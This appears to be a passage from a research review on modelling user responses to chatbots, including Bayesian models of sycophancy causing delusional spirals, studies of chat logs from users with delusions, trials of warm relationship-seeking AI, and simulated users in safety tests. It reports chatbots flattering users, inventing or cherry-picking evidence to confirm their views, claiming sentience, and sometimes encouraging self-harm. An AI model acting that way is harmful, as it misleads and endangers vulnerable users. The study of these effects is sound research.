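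The model can also err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating risk. Suppose a new AI policy encourages users to withdraw from their friends, until 90% of those in reliance are isolated. Their average risk per turn when the AI agrees rises to 0.32, but the model still predicts 0.20. An AI that plans with this model would treat isolating its users as harmless, because the state does not include isolation.

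The obvious fix is to split reliance into two states, with and without friends, though this adds more probabilities to estimate. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats the user's state as a set of components carried from one interaction to the next, and recommends that an evaluation include only those that researchers can justify and measure. This keeps a model testable, but it can leave out variables that matter a great deal and can't be measured from a chat.

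Another option is to treat friends as an outside influence. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) includes a term for such influences in its equation for the user's next state, alongside the actions of the AI and the user. This works for passing events, such as one bad day, but isolation keeps affecting the user turn after turn, so it belongs in the state.

If the AI can't observe whether the user has friends, it can track the probability that they do. In the example, this probability starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.76 after three turns without harm. The user's stage and this probability together form a Markov state again. This works only if the modeller thought to include friends and knows how much they change the risk.

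## Theoretical models of how a user's beliefs respond

The user-response model specifies how the modeller's record of the user changes after each reply. For a belief about a single fact, the standard starting point is Bayes' rule, which gives how much a rational person should change their mind when they see a piece of evidence. Chandra and colleagues used it to study *delusional spiralling*, in which people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously confident of something false. They asked whether *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or validate whatever the user expresses, could cause this even in a user who reasons perfectly.

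### The four steps of a round

The fact is again whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In every simulation they are safe, and the user starts undecided at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of data about the fact. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
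3. The chatbot reports one piece of data, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

In the third step of each round, the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply with probability π and an impartial one otherwise. To reply *impartially*, it picks one of the two pieces of data at random and reports it truthfully. To reply *sycophantically*, it gives whatever report will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they have just stated, whether or not the report is true. The chatbot has no position of its own, so it validates a true opinion as readily as a false one. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a *factual* sycophant, which may report only data it received but chooses the piece that increases the user's confidence more.

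Chandra and colleagues call a user *naive* if they assume the chatbot is impartial and *informed* if they suspect it of sycophancy. The informed user knows how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one, so they start by treating every value of that frequency, π, from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

A *catastrophic delusional spiral* occurs if the user's confidence in the falsehood reaches 99% at any point in a 100-round conversation. The threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose the model's numbers arbitrarily, and say that other choices change the rates but not the pattern.

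### Twelve reports from even odds to 99%

A naive user takes every report as an honest sample of the data. A report that vaccines are dangerous has probability 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A report that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of report matters. Starting from even odds, eleven more reports of danger than of safety raise the odds to 86.5 to 1, or 98.9% confidence in the falsehood. A twelfth raises them to 129.7 to 1, or 99.2%.

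An impartial chatbot rarely gives the falsehood a lead of twelve reports, because three in five favour the truth. A sycophantic chatbot's reports also depend on the user's belief. If the user's confidence in the falsehood is b, the next report supports the falsehood with probability πb + 0.4(1 − π). When π is 0.5, this probability is one half at b = 0.6, so a user tends to drift towards the truth below 60% confidence and away from it above 60%. A single misleading report is enough to take an undecided user to 60%. If π is below 1/6, there is no such threshold, and the reports move even a convinced user towards the truth on average.

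The naive user's belief moves up or down one step at a time, so we can calculate the chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood without simulation. We derived the figures below from the model's assumptions, and they do not come from Chandra and colleagues' paper. They are for an unlimited number of rounds, so the rates for 100 rounds cannot be higher.

| Sycophancy rate π | Chatbot may invent data | Chatbot reports only true data |
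|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

In the simulations with invented data, the rate of catastrophic spirals is close to zero for an impartial chatbot, significantly higher at π = 0.1, and about one half at π = 1. At π = 1 the reports contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of whichever side their first few statements happened to favour. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) re-ran the model and found 44.5% of naive users deluded at π = 0.8, although this counts only users who were over the threshold at the end of 50 rounds, not everyone who crossed it at some point.

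Invented data explains only part of these rates. Chandra and colleagues compared the sycophant with a chatbot that makes up reports at random, regardless of what the user thinks. The random chatbot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer at every positive value of π. When half of the chatbot's replies are invented, a naive user's chance of ever reaching the threshold is 9% if the inventions are random and 31% if they are sycophantic. Random errors cause fewer spirals because they tend to cancel out instead of pushing the user in the direction they already lean, as sycophantic errors do.

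The factual sycophant causes harm by choosing which true data to report. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. At least one of the chatbot's two pieces of data supports this opinion 64% of the time, and the chatbot reports it. An impartial chatbot would support the opinion only 40% of the time. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true data lowered the rate of spirals considerably, but at π = 0.1 the rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline. A chatbot that cites real sources for everything it says can therefore still mislead a user who assumes that it chose those sources fairly.

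### What "ideal Bayesian" leaves out

According to the paper's title, sycophantic chatbots cause spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". The naive user is ideal only in a narrow sense, because they apply Bayes' rule without error to a false assumption about how the chatbot selects its reports. Chandra and colleagues define their model formally but obtain its spiral rates by simulation, although The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, describes a formal proof.

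Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, trace the problem to the same assumption. In their model, the user picks a hypothesis at random according to their current belief and shares it with the chatbot, which generates an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. The user treats the example as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the user's expected belief is the same after the exchange as before. Individual users nevertheless become more and more confident. If the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses, someone who starts out 30% sure of a falsehood therefore has a 30% chance of eventually becoming certain of it. On average, such users would be no better informed after talking to the chatbot, but nearly all of them would feel that they had found the answer.

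Batista and Griffiths also tested the idea on 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule about number triples. When the examples did not depend on their guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using an ordinary chatbot, which fits the theory. In the more direct comparison, 8.4% of people found the rule when the examples were chosen to confirm their guesses and 14.1% when they were chosen to contradict them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

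A user with a correct model of the chatbot gives agreement less weight. Suppose the user knows that π is 0.5 and says that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot agrees with probability 0.8 if they are dangerous and 0.7 if they are safe, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.14 instead of 1.5. Disagreement can come only from an impartial reply, so it keeps its full weight. About three agreeing replies are needed to offset one that disagrees.

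Chandra and colleagues' informed user has to infer π during the conversation, and can get it wrong. Catastrophic spirals were far rarer than for naive users, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because such frequent agreement is easy to detect. The user then discounts what the chatbot says and their belief stays near 50%, so they avoid delusion but learn almost nothing about vaccines. Informed users did worse with the factual sycophant than with the one that invents data, probably because choosing which true facts to present leaves fewer signs of sycophancy.

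### A limit for users whose model is right

Chandra and colleagues simulate how often a user with a correct model can become certain of a falsehood. Their assumptions also imply a general limit on how often this can happen. The derivation here is not in their paper.

Let O be the user's odds that the falsehood is true. For each possible report x, let F(x) be the probability the user gives to that report if vaccines are dangerous, and T(x) the probability if they are safe. Both take into account everything the user has learned about π so far. Bayes' rule gives:

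O(next) = O × F(x) / T(x)

Vaccines are in fact safe. If the user's model is right, each report x therefore occurs with probability T(x), and the expected value of the new odds is:

Σ T(x) × O × F(x) / T(x) = O × Σ F(x) = O

The odds can rise or fall in any given conversation, but their expected value never changes. The user's own statements do not affect this, because the user draws them from a belief they already hold and so learns nothing from them. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves in the same way that the odds in a Bayesian test are a martingale.

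Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a martingale that starts at Z and never goes below zero has a probability of at most Z/u of ever reaching u. An undecided user's odds on the falsehood start at 1, and 99% confidence means odds of 99. The user's chance of ever becoming 99% confident of the falsehood is therefore at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long the conversation lasts.

This limit is an average over sycophancy rates drawn from the user's prior, which here gives equal weight to all values from 0 to 1. It does not hold separately for each rate, so the figure can exceed 1/99 at some values of π, but it can exceed 2/99 on at most half of the range. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, draw the same distinction for statistical tests and warn against relying on an average guarantee when the stakes are high and the prior is a convenient guess.

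The published plots are consistent with this. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds*, the vertical axis for informed users reaches only 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users. The increase that Chandra and colleagues found for informed users therefore falls within a range of about one percentage point, which 10,000 conversations per setting are enough to detect. Konigsberg found fewer than 0.2% of informed users deluded at any value of π, again counting only at the end of 50 rounds.

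*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as quite tight in practice, and it is tight here too. A naive user who talks to an impartial chatbot has a correct model, and their exact chance of ever reaching the threshold odds of 99 is 0.77%, compared with the bound of 1.01%. The exact chance is lower because the user's odds jump past 99, from 86.5 to 129.7.

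The naive user is an informed user whose prior puts all its weight on π = 0. For this user, the limit holds only if the chatbot is never sycophantic. Less extreme mistakes about π raise the limit gradually. Fanous and colleagues measured sycophancy at 50–70% across several models in 2025, which Chandra and colleagues cite as a rough guide to real systems. If π always lies in that range, but the user considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, the limit rises to about 5%. The limit is also higher for people who were already inclined to believe the falsehood. Someone who starts out 90% confident in it has odds of 9, so the limit is 9/99, or about 9%.

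Although the calculation limits near-certainty to 1% of undecided users, it allows up to a third of them to reach 75% confidence in the falsehood at some point. Chandra and colleagues also note that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." That is a good reason to worry about informed users, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that ideal reasoning offers little protection.

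Chandra and colleagues treat their idealised user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist spiralling. The naive user isn't such a limit, because a person who ignores a chatbot's reports is a worse Bayesian but never spirals. The rates in the table are for a user who completely trusts the chatbot to be impartial, and real people vary in how much they trust chatbots.

Konigsberg focuses on an extension in which the user later has a ten-round conversation with a second person, who assumes the user is an honest informant. At π = 0.8, this listener's average confidence in the truth was 9.8 percentage points lower with a naive user, and 9.4 points lower with an informed user, than if the chatbot had been impartial. Konigsberg argues that informed users pass on moderate errors that sound reasonable, while listeners can discount a naive user's more extreme ones, although the model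 does not include any such discounting.

A simpler explanation is that both groups have little accurate information to pass on. At high values of π, naive users split between the truth and the falsehood while informed users' beliefs stay near 50%, so the average listener misses out on roughly the same amount of information with either group. For informed users, this is mostly a loss of knowledge rather than the spread of a delusion.

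### Beliefs that sustain themselves

The tipping point in the naive user's belief has a counterpart in a model by Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*. It replaces rounds with continuous time and Bayes' rule with an equation from physics. Let p be the user's confidence in the false view, and let L = ln(p/(1 − p)), so that L is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The belief changes at the rate:

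dL/dt = aL − r₂e^L + r₁e^(−L) − r₂ + r₁

Without a chatbot, the user drifts towards the false view at rate r₁ and back at rate r₂, and their confidence in the false view settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂). The *feedback gain* a measures how strongly the conversation pushes the user in the direction they already lean. It is the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much flattery sways the user, so there is no feedback if either is zero.

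Suppose first that r₁ and r₂ both equal r. While a is less than 2r, every belief returns to 50%. Once a exceeds 2r, the midpoint becomes unstable and two new resting points appear, one on each side, a change called a *pitchfork bifurcation*. Even the smallest initial lean then determines which side the user's belief settles on, and the belief stays there without further evidence.

The threshold is an exact property of the equation, but crossing it does not necessarily produce a delusion. If the gain a is 10% above the threshold, the user's belief settles at about 68% or 32%. At twice the threshold, it settles at 90% or 10%. To hold a user at 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic, the gain would have to be almost eleven times the threshold.

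Most users have some initial tendency one way or the other. Take r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, so that the user would settle at 40% confidence in the false view without a chatbot. Solving the equation for different gains gives:

| Feedback gain a | Where confidence in the false view settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 7% if it starts below about 61%, 84% if it starts above |

At a gain of 1.5, sycophancy makes this user more accurate because it amplifies their lean towards the truth. The false resting point appears only at a gain of about 1.7. Above that, two people with identical tendencies can settle at different resting points, one true and one false, because one of them had a bad week before the first conversation.

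Ghosh and colleagues then add outside evidence, which pushes L down by an amount that depends on the sources' reliability and the user's trust in them. For the user in the table with a gain of 2, a steady push of more than about 0.33 removes the false resting point, and the belief slides back towards the truth. The evidence has to last until confidence falls below 61%, after which the feedback keeps the user on the side of the truth. If the evidence stops earlier, the feedback pulls confidence back up. Evidence that a factual sycophant selects to please the user does not help, because it adds to the gain.

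They also suggest a test for sycophancy. An undecided user could start several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the chatbot supports opposite conclusions, it is probably following the user's lead.

The equation's simplicity limits the model. Ghosh and colleagues describe a user below the threshold as a rational Bayesian, but without new evidence this user's belief returns to its starting tendency, whereas a Bayesian would keep what they had learned. The model also assumes that flattery hardly sways an informed user, by setting the gain close to zero. This assumption removes the small remaining risk that Chandra and colleagues found for informed users. The gains and drift rates are illustrative, unlike the influences that Mehta and colleagues estimated from chat logs.

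All of these models leave out whatever else influences the user during the conversation. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes earlier work on delusional spiralling for this omission, and places users in a network where other people also affect their beliefs.

### Overreliance in a population

Other people can also affect whether someone checks what an AI tells them. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly face a task and choose whether to solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. Each option's value depends on the person's skill, the effort involved and their trust in the AI. People usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest value.

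Trust changes with experience. Users who verify an answer learn whether it was right, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism. In one version of the model, people also see what their neighbours do, and accepting answers unchecked becomes more attractive as more neighbours do it, an effect Biswas calls *social proof*.

Biswas proves a tipping result for a simplified version, in which everyone is identical and either accepts answers unchecked or is careful. Let u be the share who accept unchecked, s the strength of social proof, c the advantage of being careful, and θ how consistently people choose the better option. At equilibrium:

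u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in u whose steepest slope is θs/4. It can cross the straight line on the left more than once only if that slope is greater than 1, so tipping requires θs > 4. Tipping also requires c to lie in a certain range, which is about 0.26 to 0.34 when θ = 10 and s = 0.6. At c = 0.3, the same population can settle with about 7% or about 93% of people accepting answers unchecked, depending on where it starts.

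The theorem is correct about identical people, but its tipping point disappears in the more realistic full simulation. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of people who verify falls from 29% to 0.2% as social proof rises from 0 to 0.6. The fall is smooth, and populations that start with high trust reach the same outcome as those that start with low trust, even where θs is well above 4. This gradual decline may be harder to notice than a sudden one. Biswas attributes the difference between the theorem and the simulation to variation between people, chance, and the way the advantage of being careful changes as people learn.

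A second theorem shows that if people adjust their trust towards that of their neighbours and everyone has the same total influence, their levels of trust become more alike but the average doesn't change. In simulations where people learned from their neighbours' experiences, the shape of the network made almost no difference to overreliance, which Biswas measures by how often people accept wrong or partly wrong answers unchecked. In every network, overreliance was between 0.30 and 0.31 without social proof and about 0.51 with it. The network mattered when people copied their neighbours' trust directly and the best-connected people were unusually cautious, with overreliance falling from 0.299 to 0.272.

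Overreliance can result from reasonable choices, since even a person who knows exactly how reliable the AI is will sometimes accept a wrong answer because checking everything takes too much effort. Biswas therefore also measures *regret*, the value people lose compared with the best available choice. On hard tasks, a good AI led to less overreliance than a poor one (0.119 against 0.280) but more regret (0.441 against 0.167), because people deferred to it even when they would have done better alone.

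Biswas then tested three remedies with a poor AI, hard tasks and social proof at 0.3:

| Change | Share who verify | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Show people when others verify | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Weaken social proof by 40% | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Make verification easier | 12% | not reported | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes from simulations that changing what people see others do works better than making verification easier, but this ranking depends on how strong each remedy is. The more effective remedy gave seeing others verify a weight of 1.0, more than three times the weight of the social proof it had to overcome, and Biswas reports that weaker versions brought only a partial recovery. Nobody has measured either weight in real workplaces. Biswas suggests estimating them from records of how often people check an AI's answers before and after they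 see what their colleagues do.

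## User models estimated from conversations, trials and simulated users

Theoretical models of belief show what would follow if users responded in a certain way, but most of their parameter values are assumed. To find out how people actually respond, researchers have analysed logs of real conversations and run trials that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. Where experiments on people would be dangerous or expensive, they have used language models to simulate users.

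### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of accumulated influence to 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model read each message along with the three before it, and labelled the message delusional if it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, other than in jokes or fiction. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

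Each of the model's four pathways has its running total of past influence, z, which fades at the rate λ. Two of these totals help to predict each message. For a user's message, the equation is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here p is the probability that the message endorses a delusion, and α sets the user's baseline. The total z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier messages, and z₂ is the same total for the user's own earlier messages. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of these two pathways. The chatbot's messages follow an equation of the same form. Baselines and strengths vary from person to person, but the decay rates are the same for everyone.

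For the pathway from chatbot to user, the decay rate λ is 0.86, which gives a half-life (ln 2/λ) of about 0.81 of a turn. A chatbot message therefore loses more than half of its direct influence by the time the user next writes.

| Pathway | Strength β | Decay rate λ | Half-life in turns | Effect on the odds one turn later | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
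| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

The turns are those of the speaker being influenced. The effect on the odds is for a single delusional message and follows from the estimates of β and λ. The last column gives the average of βz over the actual conversations. For a typical participant with no earlier delusional messages, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%, and one from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional from about 7% to 21%.

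Mehta and colleagues conclude that people cause sharp, brief increases in delusional content and that chatbots sustain it. The strongest evidence is for chatbots' influence on themselves, which raised the odds of a delusional message at least 7.4-fold for about a quarter of their messages. Users' influence on themselves had an effect that large for 2.8% of their messages.

Their other claim, that chatbots influence users for longer than users influence chatbots, is correct, but the difference is small. The chatbot's influence becomes the larger of the two only at the third turn, when a single chatbot message raises the odds by about 10% and a single user message raises them by 6%. Chatbots have the higher average influence largely because they sent more than twice as many delusional messages as users did. The uncertainty ranges for the two averages also overlap.

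Mehta and colleagues recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids harmful replies and whether it can recover after giving one. The second test is needed if chatbots mostly perpetuate their own delusions.

### Prediction and causation

To test whether chatbots influence users, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and refitted the model, which then fit much worse. The standard test statistic was 2,988.49. If the chatbot's messages did not help to predict the user's, the statistic would exceed 8 only about one time in 20.

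The statistic is so large partly because the data contain 180,921 user messages. On average, the extra pathway raises the probability that the model gives to each observed label by about 0.8%. The dependence is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but including it improves predictions only slightly.

Economists call this kind of dependence *Granger causality*, meaning that the past of one variable helps predict another even when the second variable's own past is known. It does not establish causation. Suppose a user who has slept badly becomes increasingly preoccupied over an evening. Both speakers' messages become more delusional, and each chatbot reply comes before the user's next message. The chatbot's estimated effect could then include a change that lack of sleep caused. The model allows for different baselines between people but assumes that each person's baseline stays constant.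 An experiment could separate these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce delusions.

The team recruited participants through media contacts and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. People who received similar replies but were unaffected by them had no reason to join, so the estimates probably overstate how strongly a typical user responds. Ten of the 19 participants mostly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the team did not know which model another eight had used, so the estimates of chatbot behavior may not describe newer systems well.

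The labelling program missed a fifth of the user messages that at least two of three human raters considered delusional, and about a third of the messages it labelled delusional were false alarms by the same standard. Random errors would usually make the estimated influences too small. But the program was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made it more likely to label an ambiguous user message delusional. Neighbouring labels would then be correlated even if the chatbot had no effect on the user. The model treats every label as correct, so its margins of error don't account for this problem.

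### What the conversations contained

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied such conversations in more detail in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, applying 28 labels to 391,562 messages, also from 19 users. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

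More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some sign of sycophancy, but these signs include summarising what the user has just said, which can be harmless and occurred in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Moore and colleagues did not compare these logs with ordinary conversations, so the percentages cannot show which behaviours are specific to delusional conversations.

Romantic and delusional content often occurred together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one that didn't. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express it. Mehta and colleagues' model tracks only delusional messages,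 so any effect of the romantic bond on the user's beliefs could be mistaken for an effect of those messages.

Because the stakes were high, two researchers read every message that the program had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

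### Randomised trials of relationship-seeking AI

In a randomised trial, researchers assign each user a version of the chatbot at random, so the user's mood can't affect which version they get. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports two such trials with UK adults. In the larger one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and a follow-up about a month later.

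The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, simulating emotions, talking about itself and showing interest in the user. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the language model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction, at five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). Positive doses made the chatbot warmer, negative doses made it colder, and zero left it unchanged. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

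The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones in the month-long trial.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Effect of relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

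All of these effects except the one on helpfulness were statistically significant. The 95% interval for the effect on future companionship runs from 3.2 to 8.5 points. People who had only one session showed no significant effect on this intention a month later.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, so a user-response model that assumes a linear effect would be wrong at the top of the range. The median model released in 2025 corresponds to an estimated dose of 0.28. Warm chatbots' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

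After four weeks, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a sizeable average benefit or harm over this period is unlikely. Because a small group could do badly without changing the average much, the researchers also looked at individuals. About 23% of participants became sadder to see conversations end while liking the AI less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced one additional case for every 23 people exposed. They classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose ratings barely moved could count as a case.

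The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial therefore measures the effect of this combination of behaviours, but not how much of it comes from sycophancy. The trial also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it can't measure whether a warmer AI leads people to use it more.

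*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) measured people's opinions before and after spoken conversations with an AI. The AI was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, and this affected how people experienced the conversation but not how much their opinions changed. In the Bayesian sycophancy model, by contrast, a naive user's belief moves with every agreeing reply. The two results need not conflict, because an effect of sycophancy is hard to detect when there are few conversations without it to compare against.

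People may also be poor at noticing how much a chatbot adapts to them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants thought the gap between their own opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed much less than it actually had. A formal model should not assume that users can judge this adaptation accurately.

Participants also bring earlier relationships with AI into a study. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it became more like their perceptions of their own companions. A model that starts every user from the same state would not capture this effect.

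### Language models that play the user

Safety tests often use simulated users because it would be unethical to put vulnerable people through hundreds of risky conversations to compare chatbots. The simplest simulated user is a script. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 language models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a stressed, isolated man who gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described his situation in clinical terms on day 3, while four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently used clinical terms from day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot.

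A script gives every model the same user messages, which makes the models easy to compare, but the user can't react to the replies. If a chatbot persuades him to see a doctor on day 3, his message on day 4 is still the same. A script therefore tests the AI's policy but not how its replies change the user. Each model also had only one conversation, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

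A language model can simulate a user by writing replies that depend on what the chatbot says. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) swapped the roles in the conversation template so that a model trained to answer users wrote the user's messages. The model played 30 invented personas in 16-turn conversations that followed three preset courses of distress, with and without delusions. This method can compare how chatbots react to distress, but it is poorly suited to showing whether a good reply relieves distress, because the course is set in advance.

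*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to create 30 simulated users, then used them to test nine chatbots. Its researchers caution that they did not calibrate these users to real patients. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts and checked that each one wrote like the person it imitated. However, a person's writing style reveals little about how they would respond to a chatbot that encouraged a delusion.

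Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, try to represent what drives the user's behaviour. They describe each simulated patient by a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which of these trigger or reinforce others. For instance, anxiety might lead to avoidance, which increases isolation and, in turn, anxiety. They drew the networks from 516 published psychotherapy cases and used GPT-5 to help expand the cases into 3,096 patient profiles.

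One model, the Actor, plays the patient described by a network. Another, the Observer, reconstructs the network from the finished conversation. Training favours conversations for which this reconstruction is close to the original. This rewards the Actor for behaving as its network implies, but training does not compare that behaviour with how the real patient would have behaved.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and gave SimAI an average of 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of four simulators. It scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the best alternative's 4.47. Li and colleagues then tested three chatbots in long conversations with 42 simulated users. GPT-4o showed the highest risk and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. They acknowledge that the networks may not match what drives real patients even if the conversations are realistic,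 and that the safety results depend on the simulator being valid.

Expert ratings are also hard to interpret. *VERA-MH* (2026), which evaluates chatbots in mental health, points out that there is no agreed standard for what simulated conversations should resemble. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Simulated users may also reproduce stereotypes of the groups they represent, and a clinician who shares a stereotype might rate it as realistic.

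### How closely simulated users match people

The gap is easier to measure for ordinary tasks, where real people can take the same test. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same AI agent.

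The simulated customers were easier to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and complained less when something went wrong.

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them concern the user's behaviour, and the other two concern how often the agent succeeds and how users rate it. For each feature of behaviour, if M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate, the score is:

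100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. On the full index, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Four models specially trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general-purpose models.

The behaviour score compares overall averages, so even a simulator with a perfect score could be polite as often as people are, but at the wrong moments. A user-response model has to predict correctly how a particular user reacts to a particular reply.

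Better instructions may not close the gap between simulated and real users. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found, some features became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) had a similar problem with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8. A program trained to tell them apart ranked a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one 88% of the time. For whole sessions, the corresponding figure stayed at 85% or higher through several rounds of changes to the instructions, whereas guessing would give 50%.

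The errors also differ between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the language model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

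*SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, finds that simulators given detailed user profiles can effectively and cheaply replace people in evaluations of AI assistants. This is compatible with the other results if the aim is to rank assistants, because a simulator that makes every assistant look somewhat better can still put them in the right order. But estimating how likely a user is to be harmed requires the actual rates.

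For models of delusion or sycophancy, the most relevant question is whether simulated users change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested this by pairing each participant with a language model that had the same profile and read the same three comments from other people. The models struggled to reproduce how the participants' views changed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) examines where models' responses to persuasive arguments diverge from those of people who read the same arguments. Both studies involve brief exposure to arguments, but errors in each update could accumulate over a long conversation.

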